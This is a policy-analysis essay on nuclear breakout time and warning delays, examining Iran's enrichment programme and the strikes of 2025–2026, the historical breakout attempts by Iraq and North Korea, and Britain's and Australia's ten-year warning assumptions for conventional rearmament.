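The institute estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a nuclear weapon in 12 days, but the Algemeiner's headline gave that as the time to the weapon itself. This error matters more as enrichment time shrinks, because weaponization then makes up nearly all of the time to a bomb.

In spring 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of less than a week also covered only producing the uranium. American agencies separately estimated that producing the uranium and building a bomb would take three to six months, according to anonymous sources cited in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. A weapon on a missile would probably have taken longer still. American estimates measure the time needed to build an implosion device suitable for a test explosion (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A missile warhead has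 to be smaller and lighter, and Iran had never tested any design.

In a leaked assessment from June 2020, cited by the Arms Control Association, Israel estimated that Iran would need six months to produce enough uranium for a bomb and about two years in total to build one. If weaponization starts only when the uranium is ready, the Israelis were allowing about 18 months for it, while the Americans, five years later, allowed no more than six. The two governments may have judged Iran's skills differently. American agencies also thought, as Fortune (2025) reported, that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device". Outsiders can't check estimates of weaponization time by counting centrifuges.

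In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from weapons-grade uranium and would need months more to make a weapon. Military Times reported that he also called Iran "frighteningly close" to having one. That month, intelligence sources estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Both estimates can be right if Wright's weeks cover only enrichment in working centrifuges and the longer estimate includes recovering the uranium and getting a plant running. Wright's figure of roughly a ton of uranium enriched to 60% is harder to accept, because it is more than twice the IAEA's estimate.

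| Estimate | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | A bomb |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019, United States | About 12 months | – |
| June 2020, range of estimates | 3–6 months | – |
| June 2020, Israel (leaked) | 6 months | About 2 years |
| September 2023, ISIS | 12 days | – |
| Spring 2025, US agencies | Less than a week | 3–6 months |
| May 2026, Wright | "A small number of weeks" | Months more |
| May 2026, US intelligence sources | – | 9–12 months |

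### What the strikes changed

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined with B-2 bombers and its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence then raised its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb from 3–6 months to 9–12 months.

A second American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. By May, a month into a truce, the estimate was the same as the summer before. According to Ynet, this was because American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, arms factories and Iran's leaders, and because the first war had left few major nuclear targets that bombers could reach. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, said that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all its nuclear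 material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

The true setback may be larger than the estimate. Israel killed leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright of ISIS thought this had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the loss of Iran's air defences had also reduced the threat. His argument is about the response delay, L, because a country without air defences is easier to bomb.

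The uranium matters more than the damaged plants because Iran has already done almost all of the enrichment work on it. A hidden plant with just 150 IR-2m centrifuges, each doing the 5 SWU a year that Heinonen estimated, would need about seven years to produce enough for one bomb from natural uranium, but only a month from 60% uranium. In nine months it could enrich the entire 440 kg, enough for about nine bombs. Iran would first have to build the plant and bring the uranium to it, but the uranium is easy to move. Most of it is gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

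The institute's best guess in that August article is that between 265 and 287 kg of the stock is in the tunnels at Isfahan, up to 80 kg is at Fordow and the rest is at Natanz. American agencies reportedly believed that Iranians could still reach the Isfahan material through a narrow opening, although the site was under constant surveillance. The article repeated that Iran could turn the stock into material for nine or ten weapons "within weeks", which again assumes working centrifuges.

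Iran may have another place to enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters report, the agency told its member states on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency had also noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the IAEA is worried Iran could be moving enriched uranium to the new plant.

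### A longer breakout time with less warning

Inspectors had seen less and less of the programme since February 2021, when Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* notes that the IAEA has since worked only under Iran's basic safeguards agreement. When the bombing started, inspectors had gone more than four years without the checks on centrifuge parts that would have helped them notice a hidden plant.

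After the June 2025 strikes, Iran also kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. A deal in September 2025 was supposed to let them back in, but Iran took no steps to carry it out and formally ended it after the IAEA's Board passed a critical resolution that November (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Two months later, the agency acknowledged in a report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

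The strikes therefore lengthened the detection delay, D, as well as the breakout time, T. Before June 2025, Iran would have needed three to six months to make a bomb. Heinonen estimated that inspectors would have noticed within about two weeks if Iran had started openly at a declared plant. Defenders would then have had two and a half to five and a half months of warning. With a breakout time of nine to 12 months, they get more warning than before only if they notice within six and a half months. This comparison overstates the earlier warning, because Iran could have done some of the work in secret then too.

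It is uncertain whether defenders would notice in time. Trump said in May 2026 that the Space Force was watching Iran's enrichment site closely. Other sites are harder to judge, even when satellites can see them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* reports that in late November 2026 ISIS drew attention to a fortified complex being built inside a mountain at Bahjatabad, in central Iran. Satellite images show the first earthworks there in December 2025. The institute suggested that the complex might be for missiles or other major weapons, but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Governments may have spotted it much earlier, but after nearly a year of digging, outside analysts still could not tell what it was for.

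The loss of inspections also makes the estimate hard to interpret. The estimate of nine months to a year starts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb. When American intelligence repeated it in May 2026, almost a year after the first strikes, it was in effect assuming that Iran had made no significant progress since then. If Iran had started in July 2025, it could have finished by the summer of 2026. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R (Gulf News, November 2026), found no verified evidence that Iran had moved toward a bomb. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that month that his agency had gone about 18 months without "continuity of knowledge" of the 60% uranium, meaning an unbroken record of where it is.

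Diplomacy had not restored that record by December 2026. A preliminary deal in June was meant to end the war and open talks on the nuclear programme, and Grossi said Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire. By November, talks had deadlocked over Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium but not to send it abroad.

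Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. Four days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections of the bombed sites until the war ended for good. At the end of the month the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the IAEA would also have to condemn the attacks before inspections could resume, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش*.

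### Capacity and intent

The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that breakout time measures a country's technical capacity, while the decision to build a bomb is political. Events over the next five years supported this distinction, as the estimate fell from months to days while American intelligence continued to believe that Iran was not building a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a 2025 American intelligence finding that the supreme leader had "not reauthorized the nuclear weapons program he suspended in 2003". Anyone who treated the falling estimate as a forecast would have expected a bomb since at least 2023.

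Iran could reduce its breakout time to zero without deciding to build a weapon. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems, and that this would not necessarily mean making a bomb. His remark was not official policy. But if Iran did this and accumulated 28 kg of the material, it would have completed a breakout as the term is usually defined, though it would still be months from a weapon.

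*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes nuclear latency, a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons, as a spectrum of technologies and skills. The high end includes enrichment, suitable missiles and expertise in explosives. Breakout time covers only enrichment, so it is an incomplete measure even of capacity.

ISIS answered the complaint about intent by arguing that Iran's leaders might order a secret crash programme at any moment. Intentions can change much faster than anyone can build a centrifuge plant, so a government that plans only around what Iran currently wants could have no time left to respond if Iran's leaders changed their minds. This is a good reason to keep the breakout time long, but it doesn't help governments judge how likely such a change is.

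Iran's lack of a bomb also does not prove that it never wanted one. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, told Military Times that Iran had held back partly because it feared its enemies would detect the work and bomb its facilities before it could finish. If he is right, the three to six months Iran needed for a bomb deterred it. Iran might have enriched the uranium before anyone could react, but it would then have spent months building the device while the United States and Israel looked for it.

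Bunn's explanation fits the record, but so does the Arms Control Association's view in 2020 that Iran was expanding its programme as leverage to win sanctions relief. Iran told the IAEA about its early breaches in advance, which makes more sense if it was bargaining than if it was rushing to build a bomb. Iran could have had both motives at once, and for years they would have led to the same behaviour.

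The strikes may have weakened the deterrent that Bunn describes. A threat to bomb Iran for building a weapon works only if Iran expects not to be attacked if it doesn't build one, and in June 2025 its enemies attacked although American intelligence agencies thought it had not begun building one. The Arms Control Association had warned that military action might lead Tehran to seek nuclear weapons to deter future strikes. In late November 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said the country had achieved deterrence in conventional war and must now achieve it "in other fields". Asharq Al-Awsat's report of the speech does not record him naming nuclear weapons.

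### Warning or grounds for attack

The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* used breakout time as a warning sign. It rated the danger from Iran at 157 points out of 180, up from 151 in February 2024. Short breakout time accounted for 30 of those points, more than hostile acts, hostile rhetoric or lack of transparency. On this reading, the measure worked because governments could see Iran's capacity growing for years before June 2025 and had time to negotiate, strengthen inspections or prepare for war.

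Once the estimated breakout time fell below a week, defenders had no usable warning of the breakout itself. Even for an open violation, D alone could be longer than T. A government determined to stop Iran before it had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb would have had to act before Iran started. A short breakout time then becomes an argument for attacking first, whether or not Iran intends to build a bomb.

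In 2020, the Arms Control Association warned that a focus on breakout creates the impression that others must stop a state before it has enough material for a bomb, and that governments may use this impression to justify a strike. Trump later defended the attack by saying that Iran had been about two weeks from a nuclear weapon, a claim that Sada El-Balad's *كانت على بعد أسبوعين* describes as controversial. Before June 2025, two weeks would have been a cautious estimate of the time Iran needed to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, but US intelligence agencies estimated that it would need three to six months to build a weapon.

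The war of February 2026 is hard to explain as a response to a shrinking breakout time. The administration cited an imminent nuclear threat, but American intelligence estimated that Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb, longer than before the first strikes. In November, with inspectors still shut out and the uranium unaccounted for, Trump said "We've got time," according to Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war*, and that a decision on new strikes could wait until 2027.

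There is a better case that the June 2025 attack was a response to warning, because Iran was then within days of having enough uranium for a bomb and had just revealed another enrichment plant. But American intelligence thought the bomb itself was still at least three months away, and the inspectors were due to visit the new plant on the day the bombing began.

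## Iraq in 1990 and North Korea from 2002, two real breakout attempts

Iran came within days of having weapons-grade uranium but, as far as American intelligence could tell, was not trying to build a bomb. Iraq and North Korea did try to build one, and both started from reactor fuel that the IAEA was already monitoring, so neither had to produce its bomb material from scratch. Iraq had cut the ends off one fuel element when bombing destroyed its equipment in January 1991, and outsiders learned of the plan more than four years later. North Korea threw out the inspectors, announced what it was doing and tested a bomb in October 2006.

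### Reactor fuel for one bomb

Iraq had been working secretly since the early 1980s to enrich its own uranium. A 1988 plan called for a first weapon in 1991, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). But in January 1991 Iraq was still years from finishing its main enrichment plant and was testing centrifuges one at a time. The fuel for its two research reactors, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for civil use, offered a quicker route to a weapon.

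*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 2002) dates the order to divert this fuel to mid-August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the general in charge of the weapons programmes, wanted a nuclear explosive within six months, by the end of February 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1995) gave the target as April 1991 and reported that Iraq wanted to use the bomb against the American-led forces gathering in the Gulf.

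Albright's report (exportcontrols.info) lists 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 175 fuel elements, with an average enrichment of 84%. When new, this fuel contained about 33 kg of uranium-235. The Soviet-built reactor had since burned some of it, but probably left slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. By that standard, Iraq already had enough material for a bomb when it decided to build one.

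Iraq still had to extract the uranium from the fuel, and used fuel is radioactive and much harder to process than fresh fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on IAEA records, gives a higher figure than Albright for the uranium-235 in the used fuel. By both estimates, the fresh fuel held only about half a significant quantity, so a cautious bomb-builder would have needed some of the used fuel too.

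Iraqi engineers prepared to do the chemistry at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad. They cleared old equipment out of a building with shielded cells and installed a line to dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium. By mid-January 1991 they had tested this line without radioactive material and were ready to start. They had also built and tested most of a second line to turn the uranium into metal. They never extracted any highly enriched uranium.

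Another group was supposed to enrich the Soviet-supplied uranium, by then about 70% uranium-235 on average, to 93%. It planned a cascade of 49 centrifuges, each doing 2 SWU a year. Even if the reactor had burned none of the uranium, the enrichment would have taken only about 26 SWU, or just over three months in those machines. Building the centrifuges was the hard part. Only about 20 of Iraq's 50 carbon-fibre rotors were good enough, and the UN embargo kept out the parts and tools Iraq needed to make more. A rotor-winding machine left Switzerland in February 1991 but got no further than Jordan, where the IAEA traced it in 1995.

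By December 1990 the centrifuge group did not expect to feed uranium into the cascade until July 1991, well after Kamel's deadline. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the programme, told Albright that Iraqi scientists were calculating how to make a bomb from uranium below 90%. Using such uranium would have allowed them to skip the cascade, but they would have needed more of it.

### An inspection that found nothing missing

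IAEA inspectors visited Iraq in November 1990, about three months after the order to divert the fuel. A British minister reported to Parliament that the agency had accounted for all the material under safeguards (Hansard, 1990). The inspectors were right, because their job was to check declared material and Iraq had not yet touched the fuel. Iraq was still preparing the equipment to process it.

Inspectors made routine visits about every six months, so the next would have been due around May 1991. Iraq planned to process one element a day, starting with the easiest. If it had started on 17 January and kept to that rate, it would have finished all 107 fresh and lightly used elements, which contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, by early May. Inspectors arriving later that month would have found most of a bomb's worth of material gone. Iraq could also have refused to let them in, but that would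 itself have been a warning.

Measured from the order in August, the detection delay, D, would have been about nine months. How much warning that left depends on when Iraq could have finished a device:

| Completion date | Breakout time from mid-August 1990 | Warning if inspectors noticed in May 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991, Kamel's deadline | 6 months | None |
| April 1991, target reported by the Los Angeles Times | 8 months | None |
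| Mid-1991, earliest date several inspectors thought possible | 10 months | 1 month |
| End of 1991, the same inspectors' later date | 16 months | 7 months |
| End of 1992, earliest date according to Iraqi scientists | 28 months | 19 months |

Iraq almost certainly could not have met the first two dates. Albright reports that the IAEA's Action Team, which ran the inspections after the war, concluded that Iraq could not have finished within six months. Processing all the fuel at the planned rate would alone have taken until July. Iraq also had to finish designing the explosive lenses, which squeeze the uranium core, and the neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it settled the size of the lenses only on 12 January 1991.

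Experts disagreed widely about the later dates. The inspectors who thought 1991 was possible assumed that Iraq would solve its remaining technical problems, but the IAEA was not certain that it could have. The agency also cautioned that some of the Iraqis it interviewed still tended to misrepresent their own scientists' competence, which makes the Iraqi estimate of late 1992 hard to rely on.

American analysts had considered this route before the war. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes a US intelligence estimate that Iraq could build a device in "six months to a year" if it had highly enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that analysts had thought a crash programme might produce one crude bomb in less than a year. These estimates of T were reasonable, if a little short, but they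 gave no indication that Iraq had started.

The start date is uncertain. Iraq denied that it had considered diverting the fuel before it invaded Kuwait, but Albright reports strong suspicions that diversion had been part of its plans from the beginning. If so, inspectors missed the preparations for longer than the dates above suggest.

### Bombs before warning

Coalition aircraft began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991 and destroyed most of Tuwaitha, including the new processing line. This stopped the crash programme five months after it began. The coalition was fighting to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and did not need to know about the programme to target Tuwaitha, which was a well-known nuclear site. The programme went undetected for five years, until August 1995, when the plan became public after Kamel fled to Jordan and Iraq handed over documents it had been hiding.

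The bombing did not destroy the uranium. The IAEA Bulletin (1994) reports that the fuel in the reactor's pools survived undamaged, although debris covered the reactor pool, and that Iraqis moved some of the other used fuel away from Tuwaitha in the first days of the war. Iraqi engineers then drew up plans to rebuild the processing lines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, using salvaged and new equipment. Albright thinks that the first inspectors to reach Tarmiya, in late May 1991, unknowingly halted any such effort.

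Iraq lost this route to a bomb only when the fuel left the country. The bombing had left the most valuable material behind, as in Iran after June 2025. According to United Nations inspection records, the fresh Soviet-supplied uranium was flown out in two shipments in November 1991. The last of the used fuel followed in 1994.

### North Korea's 8,000 fuel rods

North Korea's material was plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. Reprocessing separates it chemically from the used fuel. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Under an agreement with the United States that year, it left the rods in storage under IAEA seals and froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

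The agreement collapsed in late 2002. American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart the reactor. Later that month it broke the seals and disabled the cameras, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because North Korea announced what it was doing, defenders did not have to discover the breakout themselves.

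The speed of the work was harder to judge. American satellites detected trucks at the storage site in January 2003, but intelligence agencies remained unsure for much of that year how many rods North Korea had reprocessed. In January 2004 North Korea let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, see the storage pool, which was empty. His hosts told him that they had reprocessed all the rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003, and that the plant could handle 375 kg of uranium a day.

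The claim is plausible. The rods held about 50 tonnes of uranium, which would take 133 days to reprocess at that rate, and the campaign supposedly lasted about 165 days. Hecker estimated that the rods contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. A plant running at full speed would have separated the first significant quantity, 8 kg, in five or six weeks, so North Korea could have had it by late February or early March 2003, two months after the inspectors left.

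Hecker's hosts also showed him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal. He could not confirm where it had come from, and he saw no proof that North Korea could build a weapon. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons, and it tested one for the first time on 9 October 2006. American intelligence put the yield below one kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. Breakout took about two months from the expulsion of the inspectors if the endpoint is one bomb's worth of plutonium, and 45 months if it is a nuclear test.

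North Korea may also have crossed the first of those thresholds long before 2002. American intelligence agencies had thought since the 1990s that the country might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before the freeze. If so, the 8,000 rods gave it a larger arsenal rather than its first bomb.

By the time of the test, North Korea had more plutonium than the 8,000 rods could have provided. It had restarted the reactor early in 2003 and unloaded it again in 2005. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in early 2007 that North Korea had separated 28 to 50 kg in all, enough for 5 to 12 weapons.

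### Options that nobody wanted to use

A military strike offered the best chance of stopping North Korea from getting the plutonium, but only while the rods were still in the pool. The Pentagon had planned such a strike in 1994, when North Korea first unloaded them. American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, and Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. The same risk existed in 2003. South Korea opposed the use of force, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. President Bush sent bombers to Guam in March as a deterrent, but by then North Korea may already have separated enough plutonium for a bomb and could have hidden it almost anywhere.

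Sanctions depended mainly on China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel and did not want the country to collapse. The IAEA's Board referred North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the Council discussed the matter in April but took no action. North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's nuclear test.

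The Bush administration also refused to negotiate with North Korea alone because it thought doing so would reward blackmail. Six-country talks began in Beijing in August 2003, after North Korea had, by its own account, finished reprocessing. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons, but the promise soon ran into disputes over the power reactors it wanted and over American measures against a Macau bank that handled its money.

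The defenders had 45 months before the test for diplomacy and sanctions, but only a few weeks to strike the pool, which was little time to persuade South Korea or prepare for a war. I am only partly convinced that this means they had much less warning than 45 months, because the United States had known since 1994 exactly where the rods were and what North Korea could do with them, and had already planned the strike once. Even with more time, Seoul would still have been within artillery range.

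The inequality D + L < T assumes that defenders have an effective response that they are willing to use. In North Korea's case, D was close to zero, but nobody can estimate L because the governments involved never agreed on such a response.

### Different delays, different outcomes

| | Iraq | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-August 1990 | December 2002 |
| Material at the start | About 33 kg of uranium-235 when the fuel was new | About 25–30 kg of plutonium in used fuel |
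| Outsiders learned of the attempt | August 1995 | December 2002 |
| Material separated | None | All of it by June 2003, according to North Korea |
| Action during the attempt | Bombing from January 1991, as part of a war over Kuwait | Talks, and bombers sent to Guam |
| Outcome | No device | Nuclear test in October 2006 |

Breakout time would not have predicted either result. Both countries started with roughly a bomb's worth of material or more, and both could expect to have it in usable form within months. North Korea did not need secrecy. Iraq worked in secret, and in a year without a war it might have extracted most of its uranium before an inspector noticed. But the coalition had already assembled an air force within reach of Tuwaitha and was about to use it, so secrecy did not save the programme.

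More frequent inspections would have made a large difference if Iraq had been at peace. In North Korea, inspectors were already there, and an earlier warning could have given the defenders a few more days at most.

The two delays may also be connected. Israel had bombed Iraq's largest reactor in 1981, and Albright reports that Iraq decided afterwards to pursue any work outside safeguards in the utmost secrecy. North Korea could threaten Seoul, so it had less reason to hide. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a state that fears a quick attack has a strong motive to conceal a breakout. Defenders may therefore get the longest warning from the states they are least able to stop, because those states can announce a breakout without expecting an attack.

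## Conventional rearmament and the warning that planners assumed

For Iraq and North Korea, analysts could compare the material each country held with the amount a bomb requires. Conventional rearmament has no such threshold, because a country builds factories, ships and aircraft and trains people to use them, and no single tank or squadron makes it able to win a war. How much it needs depends on whom it means to fight, how far away they are and what they build in the meantime. Britain after the First World War and Australia from the 1970s both handled this problem by assuming that a major war or attack was at least ten years away. Britain kept this assumption after it had become false, while Australia dropped it in 2020 without having been attacked.

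### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the War Cabinet told the armed services to prepare their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight a great war during the next ten years. Later governments repeated the instruction in slightly different forms. In July 1928 the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed military policy, changed the assumption so that the ten years always ran from the current date. *The Lean Years*, the opening chapter of an official history of British war production, gives the new wording: "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had pressed for the change. The committee had to review the assumption every year, but it stayed in force unless somebody objected. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, argued that nobody could rule out war for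 ten years from any given moment.

The rule contained no estimate of how fast another country could arm, but it made sense only if Britain's likely enemies would need a long time to prepare or would give clear signs of trouble first. For Germany, the argument was about industry. The country would have to rebuild almost everything, because the Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and forbade it tanks and military aircraft. According to the Lexington Institute opinion piece *The Ten Year Rule And Nuclear Negotiations With Iran*, people argued at the time that ten years was more than enough for Britain to respond to any threat, including a rearming Germany.

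Japan already had a powerful navy, and Maurer (2012) describes its rapid growth as a serious challenge to Britain after the First World War. The Admiralty treated Japan as the only possible enemy at sea. Ten years of peace with Japan therefore depended on treaties that limited both navies and on Japan choosing not to fight. In 1925 Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, told the committee that he expected danger signs in Europe before any major clash in the Far East.

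Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, so the assumption of 1919 proved correct. The rolling version was also correct when the committee adopted it, eleven years before the war. It became false in September 1929, and Britain kept using it for another two and a half years. Nobody could have known this in 1929, when Hitler's party held 12 seats in the German parliament, and that is a fair defence of the ministers involved. But a rolling assumption has no expiry date, so it was likely to last until something alarming happened.

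Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931 and attacked Shanghai the following January. Britain's chiefs of staff complained of great deficiencies in all three services, and in March 1932 the Cabinet cancelled the Ten Year Rule. Because of the economic crisis, it still did not let the services spend freely, and according to The Political Quarterly, the government then delayed investing in rearmament. An essay from the Lowy Institute dates the end of the rule to November 1933, when, in the historian Stephen Roskill's words, it was "quietly allowed to lapse".

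The later date is closer to the start of practical planning. According to the National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935), the chiefs of staff again reported serious deficiencies, and the committee recommended that a group of officials draw up a programme to address the worst of them. If that work began in November 1933, 20 months of Britain's response delay, L, had passed before it started drafting a plan.

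### Lost capacity and lost time

The services had many deficiencies. According to *The Lean Years*, Britain spent an average of about £23 million a year on armaments in the decade to 1933, of which the army received about £2 million. In 1923 the government had approved 52 air squadrons for home defence, but only 42 existed at the start of 1934. The Air Ministry ordered about 3,700 airframes between 1928 and 1933, and only 265 were available for new units. It shared its orders among about 16 aircraft firms to keep them alive, but Westland still made stainless-steel beer barrels at one time. The Woolwich arsenal employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. Britain had at least four great private arms firms in 1913, but only Vickers-Armstrong survived as a complete arms firm.

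When Britain started buying weapons again, new designs took years to arrive. A design for a modern anti-tank gun was available in the early 1930s, but the War Office ordered none until December 1935 and received the first 16 months later, in April 1937. In 1933 it chose the light machine gun that became the Bren, and the first British-made batch reached the army at the end of 1937. On manoeuvres that year, soldiers used wooden dummies for the heavier tanks they lacked.

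Germany could rearm faster than its lack of weapons suggested. The Treaty of Versailles had taken away its military aircraft but left it with engineers and a civil aircraft industry. British officials knew of 234 German military aircraft in February 1934, according to The National Archives. German factories built about 2,000 aircraft of all kinds that year.

| Aircraft built | Germany | Britain |
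|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 2,000 | 700 |
| 1936 | 5,100 | 1,900 |
| 1938 | 5,200 | 2,800 |
| 1939 | 8,300 | 7,900 |
| 1940 | More than 10,000 | 15,000 |

These rounded totals include trainers, so they measure industrial output better than fighting strength. The air review also pointed out that aerodromes and training take years.

Some of Britain's delay after 1934 was deliberate, because ministers wanted to rearm without disturbing normal trade. In 1936 they put back the completion of the first serious air programme by six months for this reason. Churchill, by then out of office, wanted to go much faster. Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) recounts his suggestion in July 1936 that arms might take as much as 30% of industrial capacity. The government did not go that far, but Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* calls the increase in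 defence spending before the war the largest in British peacetime history, from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39. Aircraft output rose most steeply in 1939, as new plants came into use, including the "shadow factories" that the government had begun building in 1936 and that car firms ran.

Historians disagree about how much of the damage the Ten Year Rule caused. They long treated it as the Treasury's main means of controlling the services from 1919 to 1932, but in the 1980s John Ferris showed that it had little effect before 1924. Other causes of the damage did not depend on the rule. The end of the war had already led to much of the cutting by 1924, with the army's budget falling from £974 million in 1918–19 to about £45 million in 1922–23. Naval treaties then limited new warships, and a depression in commercial shipbuilding drove workers out of the yards.

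Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, disputes the story of industrial decline. The arms firms reorganised between the wars, and although fewer survived, they were more modern and gave Britain "a comparatively efficient nucleus for emergency expansion". Packard also thinks budget cuts did less to damage relations between the state and the arms makers than the belief, among officials planning for the next war, that specialist producers mattered less because ordinary firms had mass-produced munitions during the First World War.

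The aircraft figures partly support Packard. British output passed Germany's in 1940, so the industry had kept enough skill to expand quickly once it had orders and new buildings. The army's record fits the older view better, because its suppliers had to start almost from nothing. The rule probably delayed Britain's rearmament more than it permanently reduced its capacity. It gave the Treasury a standing reason to refuse modest orders that would have kept designs and tools up to date.

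### Australia's ten years

Australian planners had a more explicit argument for their ten years. Paul Dibb and Richard Brabin-Smith, both former deputy secretaries of Australia's defence department, have described it in several papers. *Australia's management of strategic risk in the new era* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2017) traces it to a conclusion of the 1970s that no country in the region could mount a serious assault on Australia, and that developing the means would take a decade or more. The ten years therefore measured only how long an adversary needed to build the capability, and its leaders might need far less time to decide on an attack.

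The government published its full reasoning in the 1987 defence white paper, which *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) quotes at length. An invader would need ships, aircraft and transportable forces that no neighbour had. These were among the most expensive and sophisticated kinds of military equipment, and a country could not hide that it was buying them and bringing them into service. The invader's forces would then need many years to learn to use them together in an assault on Australia. In the meantime, Australia could expand its own forces from a small core.

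In the inequality D + L < T, planners assumed that the detection delay D was short, because warships are hard to hide, and that T was at least ten years. Officials knew that the plan also depended on governments acting on warning. A secret 1983 policy document said the approach was "not without risks", and some people in defence never trusted it.

Warning time measured this way can run out without any hostile decision. A country may build a large navy to protect its trade or to deter someone else, and after ten years have most of what it would need to attack Australia. If its leaders then turn hostile, the years of building give no further warning. As Dibb and Brabin-Smith wrote in 2017, motive and intent can change much more quickly than a country can develop military capability.

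They thought China's growth had brought Australia close to this position. China already had the largest navy in Asia and was developing forces for operations far from home. They found no sign at the time that it wanted to attack Australia, and still expected long warning of a major assault, because a serious dispute would have to come first. But officials would increasingly have to judge motives from poor evidence. Their list of warning signs included overseas bases, bigger exercises, more espionage and more aggressive propaganda. Several of these have innocent explanations, and there would probably be no obvious threshold at which to act.

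Official policy took longer to change. The 2016 white paper described "no more than a remote possibility" of an attack on Australian territory before 2035. Four years later, the Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020) stated that ten years' warning of a major conventional attack was no longer an appropriate basis for planning. It cited the growth of military forces in the region and how quickly countries could deploy them.

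The update also defined warning time differently, as the period between Australia establishing that an adversary intends to attack and the adversary being able to launch a major attack. The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a country needs ten years to build an invasion force and one more to prepare it for a particular war. If it decides to attack before it builds anything, and Australia learns of the decision at once, both definitions give at least ten years of warning. If it decides after the force exists, the new definition gives only the year of preparation, minus the time Australia takes to recognise the decision.

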